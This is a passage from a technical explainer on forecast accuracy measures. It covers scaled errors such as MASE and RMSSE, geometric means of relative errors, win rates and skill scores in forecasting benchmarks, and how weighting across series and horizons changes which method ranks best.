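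When each series has only one test period, the square root in RMSSE turns the squared error back into an absolute error, so averaging RMSSE over many such series rewards forecasts of the median. With many test periods per series, the average rewards forecasts close to the mean.

The 23 month-to-month changes in the lubricant's sales history add up to 38 units in absolute value, so q is 1.65. Always forecasting zero has a MASE of 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the historical mean, but its RMSSE is slightly higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.35. MASE can be calculated for this series, but like MAE it favours the forecast of zero.

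To score methods A and B on every measure, suppose that the two products sell exactly 10,000 and 10 units in each test month, and that each forecast misses by the method's MAE for that product. Suppose also that sales varied more in the history, changing from month to month by an average of 1,000 and 4 units, with a root mean square change of 1,250 and 5. The last two columns weight the two products equally.

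| Measure | A, large | A, small | B, large | B, small | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 5.0% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| sMAPE, all forecasts too high | 4.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 22.4% | 7.2% |
| sMAPE, all forecasts too low | 5.1% | 66.7% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 35.9% | 7.9% |
| WAPE for each product | 5.0% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| MASE | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
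| RMSSE | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

B is better on all of them. MAPE and WAPE agree only because sales are constant in the test period. Averaging scaled errors with equal weight for each series is also a choice, and it has problems when the ratios vary widely.

### Hyndman and Koehler's case for scaled errors

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) argued that commonly used measures were unreliable for ordinary data and introduced MASE. They tested four simple methods on three real series, measuring errors on both historical and held-out data. The methods were the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing.

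| Series | Feature that causes trouble | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Series N0472 from the M3-competition | Consecutive values that are equal | The naive error is zero, so measures that divide by it fail |
| Monthly log returns on Walt Disney shares | Zeros and negative values | Percentage errors divide by zero, and sMAPE can be negative |
| Monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers | Many zeros | Both percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast divide by zero |

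Some values were infinite because a non-zero error was divided by zero, and others were undefined because zero was divided by zero. Of the measures they compared for use across series, only MASE gave usable results for all three series. They stress that the series are not unusual, since demand data often contain zeros and repeated values are common in real data.

They also objected to the alternatives on statistical grounds. Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period gives a ratio with an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the naive error can be arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing a method's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on the same held-out data avoids this, but requires several forecasts of the same series. MASE can be computed from a single forecast because its divisor comes from the series' history. They concluded that scaled errors should become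 the standard measure, and recommended against every measure that the M- and M3-competitions had used.

The examples are a strong argument against using percentage errors on series with zeros or negative values, but a weaker one against using them on series that stay well above zero. Hyndman later wrote in Hyndsight that he would be happy with either MASE or the original MAPE where MAPE makes sense. The examples show that MASE can be calculated, but they don't show that the historical naive error is always a fair measure of how difficult a series is to forecast.

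### When the historical scale misleads

If every value in the history is the same, as with a new spare part that has not sold yet, q is zero and MASE is infinite or undefined. A very small q is harder to notice and can do more harm. Suppose a supply contract kept sales of the large product almost constant, so that they changed by only 8 units a month on average, and then ended. With the same test errors as before, A has a MASE of 62.5 on the large product and B has 63.75. Averaged with the small product, A scores 31.9 and B scores 32.0. A is ahead again, and the large product dominates the average as it did with pooled MAE, but this time because its past sales barely changed, not because its sales are high.

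Any series whose variation changes after the forecast origin has this problem to some degree. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate it with a series whose level shifts at the forecast origin. The model's MASE is above 1, so it seems worse than the seasonal naive forecast, but that forecast has a larger error on the held-out data.

A recent benchmark for large pretrained forecasting models shows how far above 1 MASE can go. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) strengthened one feature of real series at a time, such as the trend, and scored forecasts of the altered copies. They divided by the naive error in the original history, so that the extra variation would not enlarge the divisor and make the models look better. On one set of series with steeper trends, the best of ten methods, Google's TimesFM 3.0, had a MASE of 2.48, while the seasonal naive forecast scored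 7.34. A reader who saw only the 2.48 might conclude that TimesFM 3.0 was worse than a naive forecast, when its score was about a third as large. Comparing errors several steps ahead with a one-step scale can also push MASE above 1, without any change in the series.

A small divisor can also make a whole group of easy series look difficult. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, estimated how much information the past of each of 47,992 monthly M4 competition series contains about its future. He sorted the series into ten groups at each horizon, from least to most predictable, and calculated the median MASE for three methods.

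| Method | Median MASE, least predictable tenth | Median MASE, most predictable tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.731 | 0.516 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 0.780 | 0.490 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.839 | 1.235 |

The first two methods do better on more predictable series, as expected, while the seasonal naive forecast appears to do worse. Catt attributes the seasonal naive result to the divisor. A strongly seasonal series has a small seasonal naive error in its history, so dividing by it raises the MASE even when the forecast's absolute error is low. As a check, he tested the plain naive forecast with the same seasonal divisor, and its scores improved with predictability. The result matters most when a seasonal naive forecast is one of the methods being compared, because the usual divisor is its own past error.

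When a series has a short history, q is a noisy estimate. A year of monthly data contains only 11 month-to-month changes, and no two values are a year apart, so the seasonal version cannot be calculated. Davydenko and Fildes warn that very small values of q are likely in short series, and that the resulting extreme scores can dominate an average. Trimming those scores biases the average, as it does for absolute errors.

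The MASE also depends on which naive forecast supplies the scale. Over the bicycle shop's two years of sales, the quarter-to-quarter changes average 10.6 and the year-to-year changes average 3.5. If forecasts for year 3 have an MAE of 3, the MASE is 0.28 with the plain naive scale and 0.86 with the seasonal one. Both are correct, but only the second compares the forecasts with a sensible alternative. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from datasets that use different naive forecasts. The choice also changes how much each series counts in the average of a mixed collection. Switching to the seasonal scale would roughly triple the bicycles' influence.

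RMSSE has the same weaknesses, and squaring makes its divisor more sensitive to a single jump in the history. The typing mistake that doubled the MAE and multiplied the RMSE by ten in an earlier example would also double MASE's divisor and multiply RMSSE's by ten. Every later error on that series would then look about a tenth of its proper size under RMSSE.

### What to do with an undefined scale

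Among thousands of series, there will usually be some with a divisor of zero. One option is to set a minimum for the divisor, which always gives a number. But the minimum is in the units of the data, so it brings back some of the dependence on scale that dividing was meant to remove. A minimum of 1 unit makes no difference to a product that sells 10,000 a month, but it determines the score of one that sells a single unit every few months.

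Zhang and colleagues treat a series' MASE as undefined when its scale is zero or cannot be calculated, rather than setting a minimum scale. They record these cases separately and do not substitute a number. They also calculate MAE and RMSE, dividing each by the seasonal naive forecast's error within each data set before averaging, so that data sets with the largest values do not dominate. The rankings from these ratios agreed closely with those from MASE, which suggests that the choice of scale did not determine which models ranked highest.

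Recording series with an undefined MASE separately is more transparent than inserting an arbitrary number, but it leaves them out of the average MASE. A history with no changes is typical of products that rarely sell and prices that rarely move, so the average underrepresents them. If a method wrongly predicts a jump in one of the excluded series, the error does not affect the average. The raw MAE for these series would show the error, provided that they share a unit.

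## Averaging relative errors over many series

Comparing methods across many series requires averaging their scale-free scores, and the type of average can change which method looks better. Relative MAE, for example, is a method's MAE divided by the benchmark's MAE on the same held-out data. If a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another, its relative MAEs are 1/2 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the method look 25% worse than the naive forecast. If the method is the benchmark instead, the naive forecast's relative MAEs are 2 and 1/2, and their mean is again 1.25, so the naive forecast looks 25% worse than the method.

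This happens because a ratio can fall only from 1 to 0 but can rise without limit, so doubling an error costs more than halving it earns. The geometric mean multiplies m ratios together and takes the m-th root, or equivalently averages their logarithms:

geometric mean = exp((1/m) × Σ ln r(i))

The logarithms of 1/2 and 2 are −0.69 and 0.69, which cancel, so the geometric mean is 1 whichever method is the benchmark.

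The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators. When two methods share a benchmark, its errors therefore cancel in the comparison, and changing the benchmark cannot change which method ranks higher. Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean on these grounds in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper on summarising the results of computer benchmarks.

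For methods A and B from the previous section, which forecast one product selling 10,000 units a month and another selling 10, the two averages look like this:

| Comparison | Large product | Small product | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's MAE ÷ A's | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| A's MAE ÷ B's | 0.98 | 5.00 | 2.99 | 2.21 |

Both averages favour B here, but the arithmetic means are inconsistent about the size of the difference. If B's errors are 0.61 times A's, A's should be 1.64 times B's, not 2.99 times. The geometric means are consistent because they are reciprocals of each other.

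The geometric mean does not measure total loss, however. If a method cuts the error on a small series from 2 to 1 and raises the error on a large one from 100 to 190, its geometric mean relative error is √(0.5 × 1.9) = 0.97, a 3% improvement, even though the total error rises from 102 to 191. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* makes a similar point and considers relative errors a poor guide for managers' decisions, because cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting one from 10 to 5.

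### MASE as an arithmetic mean of ratios

Suppose a forecaster rolls the origin forward at a fixed horizon and collects n(i) errors for series i. With q(i) as the series' historical naive error, grouping the scaled errors by series gives

MASE = Σ n(i) × r(i) / Σ n(i), where r(i) = MAE(i) / q(i)

MASE is therefore a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios, and Davydenko and Fildes argue that it overrates the benchmark. For example, if two series have the same number of errors and ratios of 1/2 and 2, their MASE is 1.25.

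Their criticism applies when someone compares a MASE with 1. Two methods' MASEs have the same divisors, so comparing them with each other gives neither method an unfair advantage from being the benchmark. The weights are still a problem, because each series' MAE counts in proportion to n(i)/q(i), so switching from the plain to the seasonal naive scale can reorder the methods. A geometric mean of the same ratios would keep the order, because q(i) cancels.

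### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes recommend a weighted geometric mean of relative MAEs. For a chosen horizon, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark, such as the naive forecast, and find the n(i) held-out periods for which series i has both a forecast and an actual value.
2. Divide the method's MAE on those periods by the benchmark's MAE to get r(i).
3. Multiply the logarithm by the number of periods: l(i) = n(i) × ln r(i).
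4. Add up the l(i), divide by the sum of the n(i), and exponentiate the result.

Suppose three products have relative MAEs of 0.8, 1.1 and 0.5, over 24, 24 and 6 months. The logarithms, weighted by the number of months, are −5.36, 2.29 and −4.16, which sum to −7.23. Dividing by 54 gives −0.134, and exponentiating gives 0.87, an average improvement of about 13%. Without the weights, the average improvement would be 24%, because the product with only six months of errors would count as much as each of the others.

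If the l(i) are far from normally distributed, Davydenko and Fildes drop the largest 5% and the smallest 5%, then divide the sum of the remaining l(i) by the sum of their n(i). They found that trimming 2% to 10% from each end works reasonably well. Trimming does less harm here than with raw ratios or absolute errors, because the logarithms of ratios tend to be more symmetric. One drawback is that l(i) includes the weight, so a long series can be trimmed before a short one with a more extreme ratio. A series with 60 periods and a ratio of 1.5 has an l(i) of 24, while a series with 6 periods and a ratio of 10 has an l(i) of 14.

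The method also needs several errors per series. The ratio of two MAEs is a biased estimate of the true ratio if one forecasting method's errors have heavier tails than the other's, but Davydenko and Fildes consider the bias negligible in practice with more than five periods.

### Did experts improve the forecasts?

Davydenko and Fildes tested the measure on the consumer goods manufacturer's data from the previous section, in which experts could change the software's one-month-ahead forecasts. For the forecasts that the experts changed, the table compares the software's original with the adjusted version, in that order.

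| Measure | Forecasts raised | Forecasts lowered | All changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| MAD/mean ratio | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The average relative MAE shows that the experts' adjustments lowered the MAE by 10% on average. The gain was 29% when they lowered a forecast and 4% when they raised one. A company that looked only at MAPE would tell its experts to stop adjusting forecasts. MAPE favours low forecasts, so it makes the raised ones look worse than they were.

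The 10% improvement does not depend on a few extreme products, since trimming changes the average relative MAE only from 0.90 to 0.89. By contrast, trimming reverses the result for the MAD/mean ratio, which then improves from 0.33 to 0.31. There is also an improvement of about 6% in MASE. The average relative MAE weights each product by its number of months, regardless of how much it sells, so it does not measure whether the experts reduced the total absolute error in units. The study also covers only one manufacturer, with few months of zero sales.

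### Armstrong and Collopy's comparison of six measures

In 1992 Armstrong and Collopy compared error measures by how consistently each one ranked forecasting methods. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the 1982 M-competition and divided each group into five subsamples. For each measure, they ranked 11 methods in every annual subsample and 13 in every quarterly subsample.

Three of the six measures are based on the relative absolute error (RAE), which is a method's absolute error for one series and horizon divided by the naive forecast's. If the actual value is 115, the method's forecast is 120 and the naive forecast is 105, the RAE is 5/10 = 0.5. GMRAE is the geometric mean of the RAEs across series, and MdRAE is their median. Percent Better is the share of series with an RAE below 1. The other three are RMSE, MAPE and MdAPE, the median absolute percentage error.

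Reliability in the table below is the average rank correlation between the rankings from different subsamples. Agreement is the correlation, on the full set of series, with a consensus ranking that averages the ranks from all six measures. The last three columns are Armstrong and Collopy's own judgements.

| Measure | Reliability | Agreement with consensus | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity to small changes | Relation to decisions |
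|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.62 | Poor | Good | Good |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.69 | Good | Poor | Poor |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 | Poor | Good | Fair |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.89 | Good | Poor | Fair |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.89 | Fair | Good | Poor |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.88 | Good | Poor | Poor |

For one-year-ahead forecasts, they estimated that RMSE would need 170 series and MAPE 49 to match the statistical significance that Percent Better achieved with 18.

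No measure did best on every criterion, so their recommendations depend on the task. For tuning a model's parameters they recommend GMRAE, because it responds to small changes, is more reliable than RMSE and, unlike MAPE, does not favour low forecasts. For choosing between methods they recommend MdRAE when there are few series and MdAPE when there are many. They advise against using RMSE to compare accuracy across series.

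Two features of the design weaken these conclusions. The consensus comes from the six measures themselves, and three of them use the same ratios, so a measure can agree with the consensus just because it resembles the others. Armstrong and Collopy also pooled the squared errors in the original units, so RMSE's poor reliability reflects differences in scale as well as squaring. They did not test MAE.

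### Why single-period ratios are fragile

GMRAE averages the ratios of individual errors, and a single error is much more likely to be zero or nearly zero than an average of many. If the method is exactly right once, one RAE is zero and so is the GMRAE, and if the naive forecast is exactly right once, the GMRAE is infinite. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10, which affected between 2% and 4% of the ratios for single horizons. These limits are uneven on a log scale, so a perfect forecast can contribute −4.6 to the sum of logarithms, while a very bad one can contribute only 2.3.

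GMRAE and MAE can also give different results when no error is zero. Suppose method A misses by 2 in each of four periods, and method C misses by 0.5 three times and by 8 once. C's errors relative to A's are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 4. Their geometric mean is 0.5, so C halves the error by GMRAE, but its MAE is 2.375, 19% higher than A's MAE of 2. In Davydenko and Fildes's earlier example of two methods with the same expected MSE, the heavy-tailed one has a relative MAE of 0.80 but a GMRAE of 0.69.

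GMRAE rewards being almost exactly right. If the outcome is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, a forecaster who always says 9 is exactly right one time in three, so the geometric mean of their absolute errors is zero. A forecaster who always says 2 also gets zero.

Averaging the errors within each series before dividing avoids most of these problems. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live test of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, averages errors across days in this way. If the benchmark forecast misses by 1 on a calm day and 99 on a windy one, while a model misses by 10 and 50, the daily ratios are 10 and 0.51. Their geometric mean is 2.25, which makes the model look more than twice as bad as the benchmark. But the model's total error is 60 and the benchmark's is 100, a ratio of 0.6.

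### Win rates and average ranks

Counting wins also avoids extreme ratios, because it ignores the size of the differences. Percent Better counts wins against a single benchmark. A win rate is the share of comparisons, over all series and all other methods, in which a method has the lower error, with ties counting as half a win. Ties matter for intermittent demand, where many methods forecast zero. Davydenko and Fildes note that a Percent Better below 50% is not necessarily bad if many of the forecasts are identical.

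The average rank contains the same information as the win rate. With M methods,

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so a win rate of 80% among 21 methods means an average rank of 5. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, prove this and show that Elo ratings, which chess players use, also give the same order when every method forecasts every task.

Counting wins ignores the size of the differences, so a method that is 1% better on six series and ten times worse on four has a win rate of 60% against its rival. When methods are compared by average rank, the order of two methods can also depend on which others are included. Suppose A beats B on three series out of five. With no other methods, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Now add C and D, which do worse than both on those three series but fall between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes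 2.2 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks ahead of A.

| Method | Ranks on the five series | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 60% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 80% |

B is now ahead, although neither A's nor B's forecasts have changed. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) found that the same dependence affects significance tests that use average ranks. The difference between two algorithms can be significant when they are tested with one group of competitors but not with another.

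Comparing methods two at a time removes the influence of other entrants but may not produce a ranking. If the methods rank A-B-C on one series, B-C-A on a second and C-A-B on a third, then A beats B on two series, B beats C on two and C beats A on two. Geometric means of relative errors cannot form such a cycle, because the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C always equals the ratio of A to C.

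### Skill scores in current test suites

Many recent tests of machine-learning forecasters report a geometric mean and a win rate or average rank side by side. *fev-bench* is a suite of 100 forecasting tasks, each with its own data and horizon, mainly for pretrained models that forecast new series without further training. Shchur and colleagues calculate the MASE of each model on each task, divide it by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, and turn the geometric mean of the ratios into a skill score:

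skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error ÷ benchmark's error)

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts are as accurate as the benchmark, a negative score means they are worse, and 1 would mean they are perfect. The table gives some of the results for the 21 models. The average ranks follow from the formula above.

| Model | Win rate | Average rank | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 87.2% | 3.6 | 35.5% |
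| TiRex, pretrained | 77.0% | 5.6 | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5, pretrained | 76.1% | 5.8 | 30.2% |
| TabPFN-TS, pretrained | 63.9% | 8.2 | 29.8% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 47.7% | 11.5 | 16.4% |
| TFT, a neural network trained for each task | 45.7% | 11.9 | 20.5% |
| AutoETS, automatic exponential smoothing | 33.1% | 14.4 | 2.3% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 17.0 | 0.0% |

Chronos-2 has the highest win rate and skill score, but the statistical ensemble has a higher win rate than TFT and a lower skill score. The two measures diverge more when the suite scores quantile forecasts instead of point forecasts. AutoETS then has a win rate of 33.0%, compared with 19.6% for the seasonal naive forecast, but its skill score is −26.8%, which means its average error is about 27% higher than the benchmark's.

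Win rates also change in practice when the list of models changes. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report results on the same 100 tasks with a different list of models. Chronos-2 leads CatBoost, a decision-tree method, by 33.9 points of win rate in *Chronos-2* and 34.8 points in *fev-bench*, but by 11.8 points of skill score in both. They also report improvability, the gap between a model's error and the lowest error any model achieved on the same task. On MASE, Chronos-2 has an average improvability of 4.5%, and TimesFM-2.5, the next best, has 10.5%. Improvability also depends on which models are included, because adding a stronger model can lower the best error.

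Missing results also affect the averages. When a model crashes or runs out of time, *fev-bench* gives it the seasonal naive forecast's error, which lowers the skill score of a good model and raises that of a bad one. When a pretrained model's makers report that its training data overlapped with a task, *fev-bench* uses the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, for that task. It does this for 28% of Moirai-2.0's tasks, so Moirai-2.0's skill score of 27.2% partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's performance. Chronos-Bolt's own skill score is 26.5%.

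Other suites use similar averages. GIFT-Eval and TIME, two suites for pretrained forecasters, report equally weighted geometric means of errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, according to *PathFM* (2026). *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses the geometric mean of MASE ratios as its main summary and average rank as its second. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports skill scores for pairs of models on *fev-bench*, with each model serving as the baseline in turn.

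*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the skill score and win rate from *fev-bench* on 37,665 simulated tasks, in which a model must predict how a system such as a power grid responds to a change. It measures point errors by WAPE, but each task has only one series to forecast, so the sum of actual values cancels when the model's WAPE is divided by the benchmark forecast's WAPE. The result is a geometric mean of relative MAEs.

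*WhatIf-Bench* also shows how a geometric mean combines easy and hard tasks. Half of the tasks repeat a change that the model has seen in the series' history, and half involve a larger one. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 has a skill score of 84.8% on the first half and 50.3% on the second, so its errors are 15.2% and 49.7% of the naive forecast's. Their geometric mean is 27.5%, for an overall skill score of 72.5%. With an arithmetic mean, the skill score would have been 67.6%.

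A skill score also depends on how good the benchmark is. *EnergyBench* divides by the error of a naive forecast that is weak for wind and solar power, and warns that relative errors well below 1 are expected there. So a skill score of 50% on wind power and 20% on electricity demand does not mean the model forecasts wind better than demand.

### Errors close to zero

A geometric mean is sensitive to ratios near zero. Suppose a model's errors are 50% larger than the benchmark's on nine series and one hundredth as large on the tenth. The geometric mean is 0.91, so the model appears 9% better. This can happen in practice with series that stop changing, since a model can forecast a flat line almost perfectly while the benchmark makes a small error.

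For this reason *fev-bench* clips each ratio, replacing anything below 0.01 with 0.01 and anything above 100 with 100. Unlike Armstrong and Collopy's limits, these are symmetric on a log scale. If a model matches the benchmark on 99 tasks and has a ratio of one ten-billionth on the 100th, its skill score is 21% without clipping and 4.5% with it. However, if any ratio falls outside the limits, clipping can make the order of the models depend on the choice of benchmark.

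Clipping cannot help when the benchmark's and the model's errors are both exactly zero, because their ratio is undefined. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict the progress of training runs, found that repeating the last value was exactly right for 17 of 150 reinforcement learning runs. It excludes those runs for every method instead of replacing the zero with a small constant. As with series whose MASE is undefined, errors on the excluded runs do not count against a method.

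*This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces the BOOM suite of data from monitoring computer systems, averages scores with a shifted geometric mean. This method usually adds a constant to every score, takes the geometric mean, and then subtracts the constant. The result is finite even when some scores are zero, but it can depend heavily on the constant. For scores of 0 and 1, the result is 0.09 with a constant of 0.01 and 0.01 with a constant of 0.0001. The paper also reports separate results for nearly constant series, where the seasonal naive forecast has no error in either the history or the test period.

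Makridakis and colleagues, who organised the M5 competition, used a scaled error instead of relative errors, partly because the benchmark's error could be zero in the test period for some of the Walmart series.

### How much each series should count

Every average across series also implies a set of weights. The average relative MAE weights each series by its number of forecasts, while *fev-bench* weights every task equally, whether it contains one series or 30,490. Weighting tasks equally treats the collection as a sample of forecasting problems in general, so the result depends on which problems the organisers included. For example, *fev-bench* has 26 energy data sets and only 5 about nature.

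To check whether this matters, Shchur and colleagues gave seven domains equal total weight and, separately, did the same for six groups of data frequencies, from minutes to years. On the quantile forecasts, Chronos-2's skill score fell from 47.3% to 45.3% with equal domain weights and to 44.1% with equal frequency weights. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, though with equal frequency weights, for example, the statistical ensemble moved ahead of TFT as its win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7% and TFT's fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

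M5 scored forecasts by the weighted arithmetic mean of their RMSSEs, weighting each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days before the forecast period. Makridakis and colleagues argue that a retailer gains most from accurate forecasts of the series that bring in the most revenue. The earlier M competitions weighted all series equally.

Each of M5's twelve levels of aggregation adds up to the same dollar sales, so each had one twelfth of the total weight. The single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. A simple average over all series would have given 71% of the weight to the product-store series and almost none to the total.

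Whether method A or B scores better depends on the weights. A's RMSSE is 0.40 on the large product and 1.00 on the small one, while B's is 0.41 on the large product and 0.20 on the small one.

| Weights | Large product | Small product | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sales value, both products at $1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.401 | 0.410 |
| Sales value, small product at $500 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

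A comes out ahead only if both products sell for $1. Weighting by sales value brings the score closer to a retailer's interests, but the score still doesn't measure financial loss. RMSSE divides each error by the past variation of the series, so the same miss in dollars raises the score more for a product whose sales used to be steady. Revenue also doesn't measure the cost of an error, which depends on margins, storage and whether customers will wait.

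## Comparing methods over several horizons

When a company forecasts each of the next twelve months, the later forecasts usually have larger errors. The average error over all twelve months therefore depends mostly on accuracy at long horizons, and adding or dropping a few horizons can change which method has the lowest average error.

### How errors grow

The naive forecast is the best available for a random walk, and its error h periods ahead is the sum of the h shocks that arrive after the forecast origin. If the shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their variances add up to hσ², so the error has a standard deviation of σ√h and

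MAE(h) = σ√h × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ√h

If MAE grows in proportion to √h, where h is the horizon in months, a forecast four months ahead has twice the MAE of a forecast one month ahead. Over horizons 1 to 12, the values of √h add up to 29.2. The last six add up to 18.4, so they contribute 63% of the summed absolute error. Squared errors grow in proportion to h, so the last six horizons contribute 57/78, or 73%, of the summed squared error. The first three months contribute only 14% of the absolute error and 8% of the squared error, even though a company that reorders every month may care about little else.

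Many series tend to return to their mean, so their forecast errors level off as the horizon grows. Suppose each period's deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the previous deviation plus a shock. The standard deviation of the best forecast's error rises from σ at horizon 1 to 1.61σ at horizon 6, but only to 1.66σ at horizon 12. Horizons 7 to 12 then account for 54% of the 12-horizon total of absolute error and 58% of the total of squared error.

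A model's errors can also accumulate, particularly if it forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) derives how fast this can happen. Let ε be the model's one-step error and L the largest factor by which a step can multiply an existing error. If L is below 1, old errors fade and the total cannot exceed ε/(1 − L) in the long run, which is 5ε when L is 0.8. If old errors neither fade nor grow, the total grows in proportion to the horizon when all the one-step errors are in the same direction, and roughly with the square root of the horizon when they are independent.

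Some forecasters use direct forecasting, which fits a separate forecast for each horizon to avoid accumulating errors, but this does not always improve results. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) proves that, for its step-by-step model, the gap between the predicted and true distributions grows at most with the square root of the horizon. In development experiments, a direct version of the same model did worse at every horizon.

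Methods can have quite different error profiles on the same data. *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics* (2026) compares DLinear, a simple linear model, with a Transformer, a much more flexible neural network, on simulated quantum systems. DLinear's MAE rises at first and then fluctuates around a constant level, while the Transformer's keeps growing, with higher peaks at later times.

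MAE can also rise with the horizon while the typical error barely changes. Koyuncu, DeVries and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations*, tested a neural network on electricity data. As the horizon lengthened, its median error stayed stable, its MAE rose moderately, and the tail of large errors became heavier. In a random walk, by contrast, the median absolute error grows as fast as the MAE. The electricity result comes from one model on one dataset, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

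### Rankings that cross

Suppose weekly sales of a product vary around a mean of 100. Each week's deviation from 100 is 0.9 times the previous week's plus a normal shock, and the shocks are such that always forecasting 100 has an MAE of 10. The MAE of the naive forecast at horizon h is

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9^h))

This is below 10 as long as 0.9^h is above one half, which holds up to horizon 6. The naive forecast is therefore better for the first six weeks, and the mean is better after that.

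| Horizon in weeks | Naive, MAE at this horizon | Mean, MAE at this horizon | Naive, average MAE up to this horizon | Mean, average MAE up to this horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 10 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 10 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 10 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 18 | 13.0 | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |

The naive forecast would beat the mean by 7% in a test over 12 weeks, but the mean would win by 4% in a test over 18 weeks. A reader who saw only the 12-week average would not know that the naive forecast had lost at half of the horizons. The two averages cross at week 16, nine weeks after the MAEs at individual horizons cross, because the naive forecast's early lead takes that long to disappear.

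The crossing point also depends on the measure. Under MSE, the mean becomes the better forecast at a maximum horizon of 14 weeks, so MAE and MSE rank the two methods differently in a test over 14 or 15 weeks. Under the geometric mean of the relative MAEs at each horizon, the naive forecast stays ahead until week 17, because this measure gives more weight to the naive forecast's large relative advantage in the first few weeks.

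Reporting the MAE at each horizon shows where the two methods' errors cross, which suggests combining them. Using the naive forecast for the first six weeks and the mean after that lowers the 12-week average MAE to 8.8. A forecaster who knew the process would multiply the latest deviation from the mean by 0.9 for each week ahead. This forecast would beat both methods at every horizon, with an average MAE of 8.1.

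If the forecasts serve several decisions, each horizon can be weighted by its importance. An equally weighted average of MAEs is also a choice of weights, and it treats a unit of error twelve weeks ahead as being as important as one next week.

### MASE over different horizon lengths

The usual MASE divides errors at all horizons by the average absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the historical data. For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the expected MASE of the naive forecast is therefore close to the average value of √h over the test horizons.

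| Horizons in the test | MASE of the naive forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.81 |
| 1 to 12 | 2.44 |
| 1 to 18 | 2.94 |

No method can do better than the naive forecast on this series, yet the naive forecast's score nearly triples as the test gets longer. A MASE of 1.8 over six months and one of 2.4 over twelve months can therefore come from equally good forecasts. This does not affect the ranking of methods on one series over the same horizons, since they share a divisor.

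The remedy is to divide the MAE at each horizon by the naive forecast's average error at that same horizon:

q(h) = (1/(T − h)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t − h)|

Averaging MAE(h)/q(h) over the horizons gives the naive forecast an expected score of about 1 on a random walk, however long the test period is. For monthly data, the usual scale uses 12-month differences, which match the seasonal naive forecast at horizons 1 to 12. At horizons 13 to 18, the forecast repeats a value from 24 months before the target, so the matching scale uses 24-month differences.

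Short histories contain few long differences. Two years of monthly data contain 23 one-month changes but only 12 twelve-month changes, and because those 12 overlap, they carry less information than 12 independent ones. Relative MAE also matches the horizons, since it divides by the benchmark's held-out MAE at the same horizon, but it needs several forecast origins to be reliable.

### How the M competitions averaged

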